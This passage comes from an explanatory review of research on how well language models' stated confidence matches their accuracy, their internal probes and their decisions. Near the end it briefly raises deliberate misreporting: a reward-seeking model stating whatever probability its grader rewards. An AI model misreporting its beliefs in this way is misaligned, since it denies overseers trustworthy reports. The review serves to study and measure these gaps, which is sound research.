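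The new reward reduced calibration error much more than asking the model to reflect did. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of just 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. In a separate run on maths problems, the error was 0.26 after ordinary reward training and 0.10 with the scoring rule. These are large improvements, but an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high. On those tasks the model sometimes gave conflicting answers in different attempts and was confident in each.

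In theory, a model with calibrated confidence could handle any penalty by answering only when its confidence is above the right threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on the competition maths problems. A model trained to state its confidence did as well as the penalty-trained models when errors carried no penalty, but scored lower when they did. Its stated confidence was presumably not accurate enough near the higher thresholds, where a small overestimate can lead the model to risk a large penalty when it should have declined to answer.

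### Confidence that a model does not state

A model might also contain information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence does not reflect. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activity of the ordinarily trained model to predict whether an answer was right. On the trained task, the probe's calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.37 for the stated confidence.

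This is weak evidence that the model knew more than it said. The probe was trained on answers already labelled right or wrong, so it could do well by learning that about 63% were right. It gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its average squared error was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 it would have scored by always predicting 63%.

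The probability that the model assigned to the words of its own answer was more informative. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, although it was far too high on average. On maths problems the probe did better, at 65% against 52% for the answer's probability. Models seem to contain some information about their likely errors that they do not state, but no single internal signal was reliable enough for researchers to treat as the model's real belief.

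### Changing the stakes and nothing else

If a model's probabilities are independent of its goals, they should stay the same when only the payoffs change. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 cases from 20 datasets. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has failed every course so far. The researchers first asked the model for the probability that the student would drop out. In a new conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to decide whether to provide academic support and to state the probability again. The penalty was 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then dropped out. Support therefore has the lower expected penalty when the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

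A test of six small models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from the Qwen3.5 family, varied the stakes and described the choices in eight ways, such as buying insurance or placing a bet. When the models answered without reasoning first, adding the stakes shifted their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation between answers. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply, compared with half if they had decided by coin toss.

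These models therefore had trouble with both belief and action. A shift of this size can change a decision. Suppose a model should intervene only when a student's chance of dropping out is above 9%. If it puts the chance at 5%, it should not intervene. If the serious harm of a dropout pushes the stated chance up to 20%, it will intervene, having counted that harm twice, in both the probability and the threshold.

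However, the study reports the size of the shifts but not their direction, so it does not show that the models exaggerate costly dangers. Error management theory predicts that the stated chance of a dropout rises when dropouts become more costly and falls when unnecessary support becomes more costly. The answers might instead have shifted because the question contained extra numbers, whatever those numbers meant. The study also doesn't show whether uneven rewards in earlier training caused the shifts.

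The models seem to contradict themselves partly because they fail to do the calculation. When the researchers let them reason before answering, the three most consistent models contradicted themselves on only 5 to 8% of decisions. In another test, the researchers made half of the decisions impossible to justify by replacing one or both of the costs with irrelevant details. When the models answered without reasoning first, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43% of cases.

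Further training reduced both faults. Yamin and colleagues trained each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the decision that followed from it. When the models answered directly, the shifts in stated probability fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, even for subjects absent from the training examples. Contradictions also became less common, but they remained at 16 to 43% when the stakes were described in a way the training had left out. The three most consistent models, trained to write out the calculation, contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time on familiar kinds of description. On unfamiliar kinds, two of the three did worse than when they had reasoned without the training.

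### Larger models

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had earlier tested larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on four medical tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. Their method does not require knowing how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake. If a stated 30% chance of heart disease reflects all the information the model has about a patient's risk, then among patients given that figure, the ones it diagnoses should have the disease no more often than the ones it doesn't. If they have it more often, the decisions draw on information that the stated probability left out.

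All the models failed this test on all four tasks. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Some of this improvement may come from rounding or from small variations in the stated figure between conversations. If a model rounds both 27% and 33% to 30%, for example, its decision can add information about who is ill without any hidden belief.

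In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the model also clearly shifted towards the actions suited to a sick patient as its stated probabilities rose. The pattern clearly broke down in only one combination. For the strongest models, a stated probability is therefore an incomplete but useful guide to what the model will do.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked models' beliefs and choices as they reasoned through simple grid worlds, measuring beliefs through both the models' own reports and probes of their internal activity. Reported uncertainty fell as a model approached a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the action it favoured. When the researchers gave a model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to act, its action followed that reasoning. Directly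 editing the internal activity had only a limited effect. The written reasoning clearly influenced the choice, but this does not show that the beliefs stated in it did.

### When the stated belief is itself trained

Stating a probability is also behaviour that training can shape, which complicates all these tests. Damani and colleagues used a scoring rule that rewards an accurate number but does not require the model to use that number for anything else. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues go further and train the model to produce a number and a decision that agree. But a model could learn to produce matching pairs without the number influencing the decision.

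Yamin, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model. For instance, a reward-seeking model would state whatever probability it expected its grader to reward most. Under a proper scoring rule, that is the honest probability, but only when the grader can check the answer.

Looking inside the model helps only in part, because the researcher has to decide in advance what counts as a belief. A stronger test, as with the Othello network, would alter an internal estimate and check whether the stated probability and the decisions that ought to depend on it both changed. The test should include decisions with payoffs the model had not met in training, because the small models contradicted themselves on unfamiliar descriptions. This suggests that they had learned in part how to answer certain kinds of question, rather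 than a general way of acting on what they believe.
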